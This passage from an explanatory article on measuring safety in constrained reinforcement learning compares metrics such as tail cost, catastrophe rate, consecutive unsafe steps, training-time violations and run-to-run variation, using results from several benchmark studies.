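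An average over starting states can also hide a consistent failure. Policy A's ten costly episodes might be due to chance, or they might all begin from the same kind of layout, in which the robot fails every time. Ma, Guan and colleagues object to constraints on average cost over starting states for this reason in *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021). They require the expected cost to be within the budget from each starting state separately, except where no policy could achieve it, as when a car is already too close to an obstacle to brake in time. The expected cost from each state is still an average over possible episodes, so individual episodes can exceed the budget even when the state meets the constraint.

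The same distinction applies to claims about safety during training. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove under stated assumptions that, with high probability, every policy their method uses during training has an expected episode cost within the budget. They call this being safe throughout learning. Policy B would meet this condition, although it breaks the budget in 80% of episodes.

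### Trained agents with similar averages

Trained agents can also have similar averages but behave differently from episode to episode. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) compares four ways of training agents in Craftax, a survival game in which breaking an ethical rule earns extra points. The four methods are fixed penalties, a weighted sum of reward and violations, a Lagrangian method, and an objective that credits return only while the episode stays within its violation budget. On a plot of mean return against mean violations, all four lie along the same curve.

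In one task, a violation was killing a harmless creature. The agent with the per-episode objective and the Lagrangian agent had almost the same mean return (34.2 and 34.3) and almost the same number of violations per thousand steps (1.7 and 1.6). Over about 2,400 episodes each, the per-episode agent had more than one violation in 0.4% of episodes and the Lagrangian agent in 1.3%. The gap was much wider in a task that limited how much wood the agent could harvest. At a return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes and the Lagrangian agent in 55%. Singh and colleagues matched the agents in the wood task on return only, so some of that gap may come from a difference in mean violations. They also used only three training runs per setting, and one in the wood task collapsed.

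Singh and colleagues object to averages only for harms that later good behaviour cannot undo. For a limit on power use or bandwidth, a low total in one episode makes up for a high total in another, so the mean is the right measure.

Mean cost and violation rate can even rank two methods in opposite orders. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that adapt to a new task from their recent experience, without further training. One of them, A-Lag, adds a penalty on actions with high predicted cost and raises the penalty after an episode that exceeds the cost budget. On HalfCheetah with a hidden speed limit, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD, the method it builds on, but exceeded its budget more often (15.8% of episodes versus 12.3%). Its overruns were smaller, which kept the mean down. The reversal is modest,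 since A-Lag had the lower mean cost in only two of three training runs.

Hou and colleagues trained 175 policies with seven methods on five tasks, and 18 of the policies, about 10%, met the budget on mean cost but exceeded it on tail cost. They tested each policy for only 20 episodes, so the worst 5% was a single episode. A policy that breaks its budget in 5% of episodes has a 36% chance of showing no violation in 20 episodes, so the count may be too low. On the other hand, they replaced the tasks' own costs with a small cost for large actions and an occasional spike, which they chose because it allows a large tail cost with an acceptable mean, so the 10% may not hold for the original tasks.

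### Tail costs on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured tail costs on the original tasks, with a cost budget of 25. They tested five algorithms that constrain mean cost: CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience, and FOCOPS, a simpler relative of CPO. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, using its mean action at each step instead of sampling one.

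| Task | Method | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost | Tail cost ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
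| | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | −0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

Tail costs ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, although the highest figure comes from a single training run. Only CPO on PointGoal1 met the mean-cost budget, with a mean cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139. Per 100 episodes, the worst ten account for 1,390 of the total cost of 1,900, and the other 90 average less than 6 each. This resembles policy A. SAC-Lagrangian had a lower tail cost of 116 on the same task, but its costs were also high in ordinary episodes, averaging about 40 across the other 90.

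Mean cost and tail cost together still do not determine the within-budget rate. Tetteh and Fleming count costs in whole units, so an episode over budget costs at least 26. In a run with CPO's figures, the ten worst episodes could not be two that cost 695 each and eight that cost nothing, because the other 90 would then also cost nothing and the mean would be too low.

However, two episodes at 671 and eight at 6 would fit, and so would ten at 139 and 19 at 26. The within-budget rate could therefore be from 71% to 98%. The safe success rate is probably much lower, since CPO's return of 2.9 was about a ninth of the best methods' returns.

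These policies had trained for one million steps. OmniSafe trained its CPO policies for ten million steps, and they earned about seven times as much return on PointGoal1 but slightly exceeded the mean-cost budget, so longer training may change both averages a great deal. OmniSafe does not publish tail costs, so it is unclear whether longer training would also reduce them.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, in 38 training runs with one seed per configuration:

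- Feasibility gating uses a safety critic to predict whether a violation lies ahead. The policy pursues reward where the critic predicts safety and otherwise tries only to reduce the danger.
- Budget as state shows the agent how much of its budget is left and replaces reward with a penalty once the budget is gone.
- A tail-driven Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier according to the tail of the last ten training episodes instead of their mean. The worst tenth of ten episodes is one episode, which makes this a noisy signal.
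- A quantile critic predicts a range of possible future costs for each action, and the method penalises the upper end of that range.

All four approaches failed in the same way. As the penalties on cost grew, return fell towards zero, but tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. Tetteh and Fleming could compare test results for 17 policies on that task, including one without any constraint, and none was tail-safe. On PointButton1, where they tried only the last two approaches, tail cost stayed between 200 and 420. They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, but their experiments do not isolate the cause.

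On the velocity tasks, Tetteh and Fleming got a different result with OQ-SAC, their variant of SAC, which penalises the upper end of predicted costs and explores actions that might have both high reward and low cost. Its tail cost was 0 on HalfCheetah, 0.9 on Ant and 1.0 on Hopper, and every training run on these tasks was tail-safe. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, four of the five runs were tail-safe and the fifth narrowly missed, with a tail cost of 28.3. On four navigation tasks, however, OQ-SAC's tail cost was between 204 and 468, and neither SAC-Lagrangian nor PPO-Lagrangian was tail-safe on any of them. In PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to the target, SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost was 8, a third of the budget, but its tail cost was 76.

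Controlling the tail on the velocity tasks did not require a tail-aware method. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised mean cost was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper. SAC-Lagrangian was also tail-safe, in a single run per task, once Tetteh and Fleming lowered its training budget to 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper. Markov's inequality would have required a mean cost of 2.5 to guarantee a violation rate of even 10%, which is stricter than was necessary on these two tasks. But PPO-Lagrangian was not tail-safe on HalfCheetah at any budget they tried.

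Tetteh and Fleming examined individual episodes for an explanation. OQ-SAC stayed within the cost budget in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% on Walker2d, with median returns above 2,900 in those episodes. On PointGoal2, the episodes within budget had almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes stayed within budget and had a high return, which is the safe success rate if a high return counts as success.

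Tetteh and Fleming present this as an association. Every task on which some method controlled tail cost was a velocity task, and every task on which all methods failed was a navigation task, so any difference between the two kinds of task could explain the result. Most results also come from three training runs, and the tail cost of each run was calculated from only ten episodes. To vary the danger within one task, they changed the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and trained OQ-SAC once for each number.

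| Hazards | Return | Within-budget rate | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

No policy was tail-safe, even with a single hazard. The policy with two hazards had the highest within-budget rate, but it made no progress towards the goal, and its six episodes over budget must have averaged a cost of at least 177, since the tail cost was 116.2. The within-budget rates with four and sixteen hazards were almost equal, at 62% and 63%, but with sixteen the tail cost was nearly five times as high and the return was a quarter as large. Each row reports only one training run, so the odd result for two hazards may be due to chance, and the table cannot establish how the number of hazards affects the tail.

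## What a success rate leaves out about the failures

With a cost budget of 25, episodes that cost 26 and 500 count equally as failures, and an episode that costs 24 counts as a full success. The table shows how much the choice of budget can matter for two invented policies, J and K, each tested on ten episodes. Both reach the goal every time, so their within-budget rates are also their safe success rates.

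| Policy | Episode costs, lowest first | Rate at d = 10 | Rate at d = 25 | Rate at d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0, 4, 8, 12, 15, 18, 22, 24, 26, 38 | 30% | 80% | 100% |
| K | 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 90, 500 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The policies have the same success rate at a budget of 25, but K's is much higher at 10 and J's is 100% at 40. Even a small change in budget affects J's rate, which is 70% at 23 and 90% at 26. K's rate is the same at every budget from 9 to 89 because none of its episodes has a cost between those values. Researchers who save the episode costs can report the rate at several budgets without running more episodes, so readers can check whether the ranking depends on the budget.

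Scoring an existing policy against a stricter budget is different from training a new policy to meet it. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35 on *CRAX*, a suite of simulated robot tasks. The method adapted to each budget, and tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. J's rate of 30% at a budget of 10 therefore applies only to the existing policy. The same method might do better if it trained with that budget, though its return would probably be lower.

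### How far over the budget

The simplest measure of severity is the average overshoot, the mean amount by which violating episodes exceed the budget. If Cᵢ is the cost of episode i and V is the set of episodes that cost more than d, then

$$\text{average overshoot}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}(C_i-d),$$

where |V| is the number of violating episodes. At a budget of 25, J's two violations exceed it by 1 and 13, an average of 7. K's exceed it by 65 and 475, an average of 270.

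Average overshoot can rise when a policy becomes safer. If J's episode with a cost of 26 had cost 24 instead, only the larger violation would remain, and the average would go up from 7 to 13. The measure therefore needs the violation rate beside it. Multiplying the two gives the excess cost per episode, averaged over all n episodes:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,C_i-d)=\text{violation rate}\times\text{average overshoot}.$$

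Multiplying the failure rate by the average excess gives 1.4 for J and 54 for K. But two methods with the same product can differ in how often they fail and by how much. On a task with a simulated ant, Kwon and colleagues found an excess cost of about 2.2 for both A-Lag and Safe AD. A-Lag exceeded its budget in 18.4% of episodes, by about 12 on average, while Safe AD exceeded its budget in 35.6%, by about 6.

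Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report overshoot as "violation magnitude". Their method adjusts the Lagrangian multiplier with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from control engineering. ADRC estimates how unmodelled influences, such as changes in the policy, affect cost, and corrects the multiplier for them. The method also replaces the fixed budget with a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the budget.

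Their formula for magnitude divides by the number of violating episodes, but some of their figures only make sense as averages over all episodes. In CarCircle, where a car drives in a circle, they trained DDPG, a method that learns from stored experience, with an ordinary Lagrangian multiplier. It exceeded the budget of 25 in 51.85% of training episodes, with a magnitude of 13.55 and a mean cost of 33.49. If 13.55 were the average for violating episodes, those episodes would cost 38.55 on average. The remaining 48% would then have to average about 28, which is impossible because none of them exceeded 25.

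If 13.55 is instead the average over all episodes, the overshoot per violating episode is about 26, compared with about 15 for DDPG with ADRC. DDPG with ADRC exceeded the budget in nearly the same share of episodes (51.50%), so a reader who saw only the violation rates would conclude that ADRC made no difference.

Overshoot is also useful only when the size of a violation is meaningful. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies that combine vision and language, gives the example of contact forces of 201 and 500 newtons, which both break a limit of 200. Its Violation Severity Index scores how far each violation goes beyond the limit. But a robot arm hitting itself has no meaningful magnitude in the benchmark, so any such collision gets the maximum score. The index also does not equate harm across rules, so excessive force and another kind of violation can get the same score but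 cause different amounts of damage.

### A second threshold for catastrophes

Another approach is to count the worst failures separately. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, call an episode a catastrophe if it costs more than four times the budget:

$$\text{catastrophe rate}=\frac{\text{number of episodes with } C_i>4d}{n}.$$

With a budget of 25, the threshold for a catastrophe is 100. J has no catastrophes and K has one catastrophe in ten episodes, although their violation rates are equal. A single extreme episode can't dominate the catastrophe rate as it can an average. But like the violation rate, the catastrophe rate has a sharp cutoff, so K's episode with a cost of 90 doesn't count and one with a cost of 101 would.

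Tetteh and Fleming used both rates to test whether a vision-language model can make PPO-Lagrangian safer. Their method uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text description. During training, CLIP compares pictures of the simulation with descriptions of good situations and dangerous ones, such as a racing car about to crash into a barrier. A match with a good description increases the reward, and a match with a dangerous one is supposed to raise the multiplier, though the latter had almost no effect.

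In SafetyCarReach, one of their tasks, a car has to reach a goal among eight puddles and a moving box. They trained each method six times with a budget of 25 and tested every policy for 200 episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes that were violations or catastrophes.

| Training steps | Seed | Violations, PPO-Lagrangian | Violations, with CLIP | Catastrophes, PPO-Lagrangian | Catastrophes, with CLIP |
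|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 42 | 18.0 | 21.5 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| 1 million | 123 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 million | 456 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 16.0 | 15.5 |
| 2 million | 42 | 21.5 | 16.5 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| 2 million | 123 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 million | 456 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| All runs | | 20.8 | 19.8 | 13.2 | 12.7 |

Overall, the CLIP method did slightly better on both measures, but not with every seed. It had fewer catastrophes in four of the six pairs but more violations in four of the six. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in catastrophe rate ran from 3.1 percentage points lower with CLIP to 1.9 points higher, and Tetteh and Fleming concluded that there was no detectable improvement.

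Two runs, both with seed 42, had the same violation rate of 21.5%, or 43 of 200 episodes each. PPO-Lagrangian at two million steps had 24 catastrophes among its 43, and the CLIP method at one million steps had 29. The two policies differ in catastrophe rate, but a gap of five episodes could easily be due to chance.

The severity of the failures is clearer. Nearly two-thirds of PPO-Lagrangian's violations were catastrophes. Quadrupling the budget to 100 would raise its within-budget rate only from 79.2% to 86.8%. Like K, the policies had few episodes in the range where a designer might move the threshold.

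CLIP appeared to help more on the hardest setting of MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4% and was lower in nine of ten pairs of runs. But 28.6% of the CLIP method's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian, so some of the improvement may come from cars that hardly drove. On the easiest setting, the catastrophe rate rose from 14.0% to 32.7%.

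The same problem is clearer in FormulaOne, a race track with walls. Unconstrained PPO had a catastrophe rate of 68.0% and the CLIP method had a rate of 4.4%, but PPO drove more than twice as far. Neither completed any of the track's seven stages in any test episode, so CLIP's low catastrophe rate is not evidence that it drives safely.

### Consecutive unsafe steps

An episode's total cost does not show how its unsafe steps were distributed. A robot can incur a cost of 40 by brushing the edge of a hazard 40 times or by staying inside it for 40 steps in a row. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure of this called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode τ, let u_τ be the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and ℓ_τ the length of the episode. Then

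$$\mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{u_\tau}{\ell_\tau}\right],$$

where D is a rollout, the batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates. The calculation takes the worst episode from each rollout and averages over rollouts. Eckel and colleagues do this separately for each third of training, and in their experiments they average only the highest 10% of the rollout values, much as tail cost averages the worst episodes.

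Suppose two policies produce rollouts of ten 1,000-step episodes. In every rollout, nine episodes have zero cost and the tenth has 40 unsafe steps with a cost of 1 each. With a budget of 25, both policies have a violation rate of 10%, an average overshoot of 15 and no catastrophes. But if the first policy's unsafe steps are all isolated and the second's are consecutive, the first has an EMCC of 0.001 (1/1,000) and the second has an EMCC of 0.04 (40/1,000).

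Eckel and colleagues argue that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones and teaches the agent less about where the boundary is. This is plausible for heat exposure, for example. But if each contact is a separate collision, 40 short contacts may do more damage than one long one.

In the Circle2D tasks, an agent tries to get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it. Episodes last up to 50 steps and the cost budget is 5. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, a version of SAC that constrains the tail of the cost distribution, both had a cost rate of 0.11 per step over training. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, equivalent to 10 and 25 consecutive unsafe steps in a full episode. The comparison probably understates the gap, because CPO collected ten episodes per rollout and WCSAC collected one, and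 taking the maximum of ten episodes tends to raise the score.

After training, the order reversed. CPO's mean cost was 8.28, which is over the budget, and WCSAC's was 0.01. A low EMCC doesn't guarantee compliance either. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of the five methods in the last third, at 0.19, but its agent went straight through the forbidden circle. The crossing was short, which kept the EMCC low, but the mean cost was still 9, over the budget.

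Dividing the number of unsafe steps by episode length keeps a method from looking safe just because its episodes end early. But 10 unsafe steps in a 20-step episode then score the same as 500 in a 1,000-step episode.

### Harm during training

Researchers measure a final success rate in episodes run after training, so it doesn't show how often the agent exceeded its safety budget while learning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, compared the share of unsafe steps in final tests with the share throughout training. On a task where a cart balances a pole without letting it turn too fast, four methods were unsafe in at most 0.10% of test steps. During training, the share for these methods ranged from 1.77% for the researchers' own method to 16.63% for Recovery RL, which switches to a separate recovery policy when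 it predicts danger.

Tomilin and colleagues measure harm during training as cumulative violation, expressed as a share of the budget. If Ĉ(t) is the mean episode cost of the policy after t training steps, and training runs from T₀ to T₁, then

$$\text{cumulative violation}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\!\left(\hat{C}(t)-d,\,0\right)dt .$$

Cumulative violation is 0 if mean cost never exceeded the budget, and 1 if the excess, averaged over training, equalled the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and mean cost falls steadily from 125 to 25 over the first half of training, then stays there. The excess averages 50 in the first half and 0 in the second, or 25 overall, so cumulative violation is 1. If the same fall takes a tenth of training, cumulative violation is 0.2. Two methods with these cost curves could have the same final success rate. On CRAX's humanoid speed-limit task, three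 of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues measured exceeded the budget during training, though all four met it at the end.

Later periods under the budget do not cancel earlier violations, because the formula counts only cost above the budget. But Ĉ(t) is still a mean, so low-cost episodes can mask rare high-cost ones. The measure also doesn't reflect total harm, because it divides by the length of training. A run twice as long with the same pattern of costs has twice the total excess but the same cumulative violation.

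It also matters which part of training is measured. *CSPO* (2026) reports the share of training epochs in which mean cost exceeded the budget, but only after the first 30% of training. This may be a fair test of whether a method eventually stays within budget, but it leaves out the period when an agent has the least experience of what is dangerous. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian generally had their highest EMCC in the first third of training.

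Whether this harm matters depends on where the agent learns. A robot that learns on real hardware can break itself or injure someone early in training, and even a perfect record afterwards doesn't undo that. In a simulator, a collision does no physical harm, so an agent can make dangerous mistakes that would be unacceptable elsewhere. In their 2022 comparison, Zhang and colleagues accept violations during training to get a safe final policy. They associate methods that allow no violations with known models of the system's dynamics or carefully designed safety functions, which a designer may not have.

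Much benchmark training would be impractical on a real machine. Tomilin and colleagues trained for 500 million steps, which would take one robot about 289 days of nonstop running at the simulated ant's 0.05 seconds per step. Cumulative violation in such an experiment matters mainly as a prediction of how the method would behave if it learned on hardware, and none of these experiments tested that prediction. If a robot learns in simulation first and then continues on a real machine, the relevant training harm is what occurs from the first step on the real machine onward.

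## How far success carries over from one training run to the next

The success rates so far describe already trained policies. Anyone who adopts the method will usually train a new policy, which may behave differently.

Suppose two training methods, called even and split, each succeed in 50% of all test episodes. Every policy trained with the even method succeeds in half its episodes. Half the policies trained with the split method always succeed, and the other half always fail. Someone who trains one policy and uses it untested has a 50% chance of success in the first episode with either method. In later episodes, the even method's policy will still fail about half the time, while the split method's policy will get the same result as in the first episode.

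With the split method, testing a policy for one episode before use is enough to tell whether it is good or bad. Someone who discards the bad ones needs two training runs on average to get a policy that always succeeds. Testing can't find a better policy among those the even method produces, because they all fail half the time, and the results can mislead. If a researcher tests ten of these policies for ten episodes each, there is an 85% chance that at least one succeeds seven times or more, but that policy will still fail half the time in use.

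*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of selection for robots that insert pegs into holes. Some policies learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which worked in simulation but needed precise timing. The researchers trained several policies from different seeds, measured each one's success rate with random noise added to its actions, and kept the best. This score correlated well with success on the real robot. Selection works only if the test resembles real use and failures during the test are acceptable, as they are in simulation. The resulting success rate comes from training several policies and choosing the best, so it overstates what a single training run would produce.

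*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) measures three kinds of variation separately: over the course of training, between training runs, and between episodes of one fixed policy. The even method's results vary only between episodes, and the split method's vary only between runs. Real methods' results usually vary in both ways. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents trained with identical settings had test success rates ranging from about 26% to 67%. Training scores predicted these rates poorly. The agent with the highest training score, 0.46, succeeded in 53% of tests, while the agent that did best in tests had a training score of 0.39.

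Other results look more like the split method. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), eight training runs differed only in their seed. Six got past an early plateau and scored 0.83 on average, while the other two stalled. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) found two peaks in the scores for its hardest setting, with about 40% of runs near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. The mean of such a mixture is 0.52, which hardly any run would score. The evidence for two peaks comes from ten runs and is suggestive rather than conclusive (p = 0.07 in a test against a single peak).

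### Mean, interquartile mean and worst run

Pooling all the episodes gives the even and split methods the same mean and standard deviation. Calculating a success rate for each policy first distinguishes the two methods, but it can still hide other differences. The table shows five invented sets of ten policies.

| Success rates of the ten policies | Mean ± standard deviation | Interquartile mean | Worst run |
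|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50 ± 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Five at 100%, five at 0% | 50 ± 53 | 50 | 0 |
| Five at 90%, five at 60% | 75 ± 16 | 75 | 60 |
| Nine at 80%, one at 30% | 75 ± 16 | 80 | 30 |
| Eight at 100%, two at 0% | 80 ± 42 | 100 | 0 |

The third and fourth sets have the same mean and standard deviation, but the worst policy succeeds in 60% of episodes in one and 30% in the other.

Success rates varied widely between training runs of *SPIRE* (2024), a method that combines planning, imitation and reinforcement learning for robot arms. In a task where the arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it, the mean success rate over five runs was 54.0%, with a standard deviation of 46.8 points. One policy never succeeded, one succeeded in 6% of episodes, and the other three succeeded in at least 82%, so every policy was at least 28 points from the mean. In a coffee-making task, four policies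 succeeded in every episode and one succeeded in 40%, for a mean of 88.0%.

SPIRE's main results give only the best of the five runs, as if training never failed, and an appendix gives the rest. The researchers explain that some runs suddenly went wrong during training and that five runs are too few to measure how often this happens. Two failures in five runs are indeed compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run failure rate anywhere from 5% to 85%.

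The interquartile mean (IQM), a common compromise between the mean and the median, discards the lowest and highest 25% of scores and averages the rest. A few extreme scores therefore can't dominate it, and it varies less from one set of runs to another than the median does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended it for comparing methods over many tasks with few runs each. With ten runs, the usual calculation rounds a quarter down from 2.5 to two, so it drops two scores from each end and averages the middle six.

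The IQM is a sensible way to describe typical performance, but the runs it discards may be the ones that matter for safety. In the last row of the table, two policies in ten never succeed, yet the IQM is still 100%. Measures of spread can also miss such failures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) measures consistency between runs by the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For the last row that range is zero, so the runs would appear perfectly consistent.

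Reporting the worst run shows such failures directly, but the worst result depends on how many runs there are. If one training run in ten fails on average, a set of three runs will include no failure 73% of the time, and a set of ten runs 35% of the time. A method can therefore have a better worst run because its designers trained fewer policies. Publishing every run's result avoids these problems and takes up little space. For larger sets, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a curve showing the share of runs that score above each value. The height of this curve at a stated standard is the run-level success rate.

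Tomilin and colleagues measured how much extra runs help by training each of their methods 20 times on eight tasks. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval for the final score extended about 90% of the mean in each direction. It shrank to 40% with three runs and 22% with five, and further runs narrowed it only a little. But on two tasks the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to have similar scores. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with all 20 runs, since agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful. Tetteh and Fleming found that their identically configured runs sometimes diverged substantially, and they advise anyone repeating their work to aim for the same averages and intervals, not the same individual runs.

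### What a perfect score proves

A method that succeeds in every trial may still fail in the next one. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in n independent trials is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

$$p_{\min}=0.05^{1/n}.$$

Any method with a lower success rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score.

| Trials, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
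|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

A method that fails in a quarter of training runs can therefore still succeed in ten out of ten, and one that fails in more than half can succeed in three out of three. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one trial fails. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

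Three thousand episodes of one policy can show that this policy rarely fails. They are easy to simulate, and a real robot would need about 42 hours to run them at 50 seconds each. Making the same claim about the policies a method produces would take 3,000 training runs, which is hardly ever practical.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions of use. If a simulator and a policy are both deterministic, running the same layout a hundred times gives the same episode each time and proves no more than running it once. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, retesting the same saved model gave the same result every time. Physical tests are less repeatable. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which compares methods for teaching a cheap robot arm by example, found that the same policy scored differently when the arm repeated the same ten object placements.

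### Why 300 episodes can count as ten

Suppose a researcher trains three policies and tests each for 100 episodes. Episodes from the same policy tend to succeed or fail together, so the 300 episodes provide less evidence about the method than 300 independent trials would. With the split method, the result of each policy's first episode determines the results of the other 99, so there are only three independent results.

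Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. For k runs of m episodes each, the effective number of independent trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where ρ is the within-run correlation, the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes from the same run. It equals the variance of the policies' true success rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is their mean. For the even method ρ is 0 and all 300 episodes count. For the split method it is 1 and they count as three. With ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, which leaves about ten effective trials.

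More episodes per policy would hardly help. At ρ = 0.3, three runs can provide at most 3/0.3 = 10 effective trials, however many episodes each has. Spreading the same 300 episodes over 30 runs would provide about 81, but would require 27 more training runs.

A correlation of 0.3 falls between the values implied by two sets of results. The five SPIRE runs on the wrench task imply a value near 0.9. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* reports success rates from 26% to 67%, a spread that implies only about 0.07. Even at that value, 300 episodes from three runs would count as fewer than 40 independent trials.

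If all 300 episodes succeed, the results don't vary, so the reader can't estimate ρ from them and has to assume a value. Putting the effective number of trials into the formula for a perfect score gives an approximate lower bound on the method's success rate of 99% if ρ is 0, 74% if it is 0.3 and 37% if it is 1.

Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating one result per run and basing the interval on those results. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) does this with five training runs per method. It also keeps every run in the average, including one that collapsed.

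### Two protocols from 2026

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained each method from ten seeds and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes. An episode counts as safe only if the robot never breaks a constraint, so their safety rate is a within-budget rate with a budget of zero. In both tasks, following the target path exactly would break the constraint. A quadrotor drone has to fly a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres without crossing a ceiling at 3 metres, and a simulated vehicle has to stay in its lane while following a winding path that leaves it.

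Their own method, PS2-RL, first trains a backup policy that can bring the robot back to a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. A final layer then changes each action of the main policy as little as necessary so that the robot can still return to that region. They compared PS2-RL with several other methods, including model predictive shielding (MPS), which switches to a recovery policy when it predicts that an action would prevent a safe return.

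| Task | Method | Safe episodes, all runs | Interquartile mean of runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | CPO | 70.0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 64.3% | 0% |
| | SAC with a high penalty | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| | PS2-RL | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lane | CPO | 64.2% | 73.7% | 0% |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| | MPS | 97.8% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| | PS2-RL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

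CPO's figures on the drone task are consistent with seven policies that were always safe and three that never were. The IQM drops the two best and two worst policies, which leaves five safe and one unsafe, or 83.3%. SAC-Lagrangian's figures on the lane task are consistent with three policies that were always safe and seven that never were, so the IQM is lower than the overall rate. In both cases, only the worst run shows directly that some policies failed completely.

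The lane task also gives a real example of the contrast between the split and even methods. Without testing, an MPS policy is a much better choice than a SAC-Lagrangian one. But MPS failed at a similar low rate in every run, so testing several of its policies to pick one would help little. If SAC-Lagrangian really did produce three policies that were safe in all 1,000 episodes, someone could train a few, keep one that passes the same test, and be 95% confident that it fails in less than 0.3% of episodes.

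A safe policy also has to perform its task. On the drone task, CPO's typical position error was 10.6 metres, for a loop with a radius of 1.5 metres, so its safe drones may not have flown the loop. PS2-RL's typical error was 0.59 metres.

PS2-RL's ten perfect runs would by themselves support a run-level rate of only 74%. But Yun and colleagues also prove that the final layer keeps the robot safe whatever the main policy has learned, given an accurate model of the robot and a starting state from which the backup policy can recover. The test episodes started only from such states. Because the proof holds for any main policy, it also covers future training runs, but it doesn't cover the main policy without the layer. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from one trained drone policy, the drone crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes.

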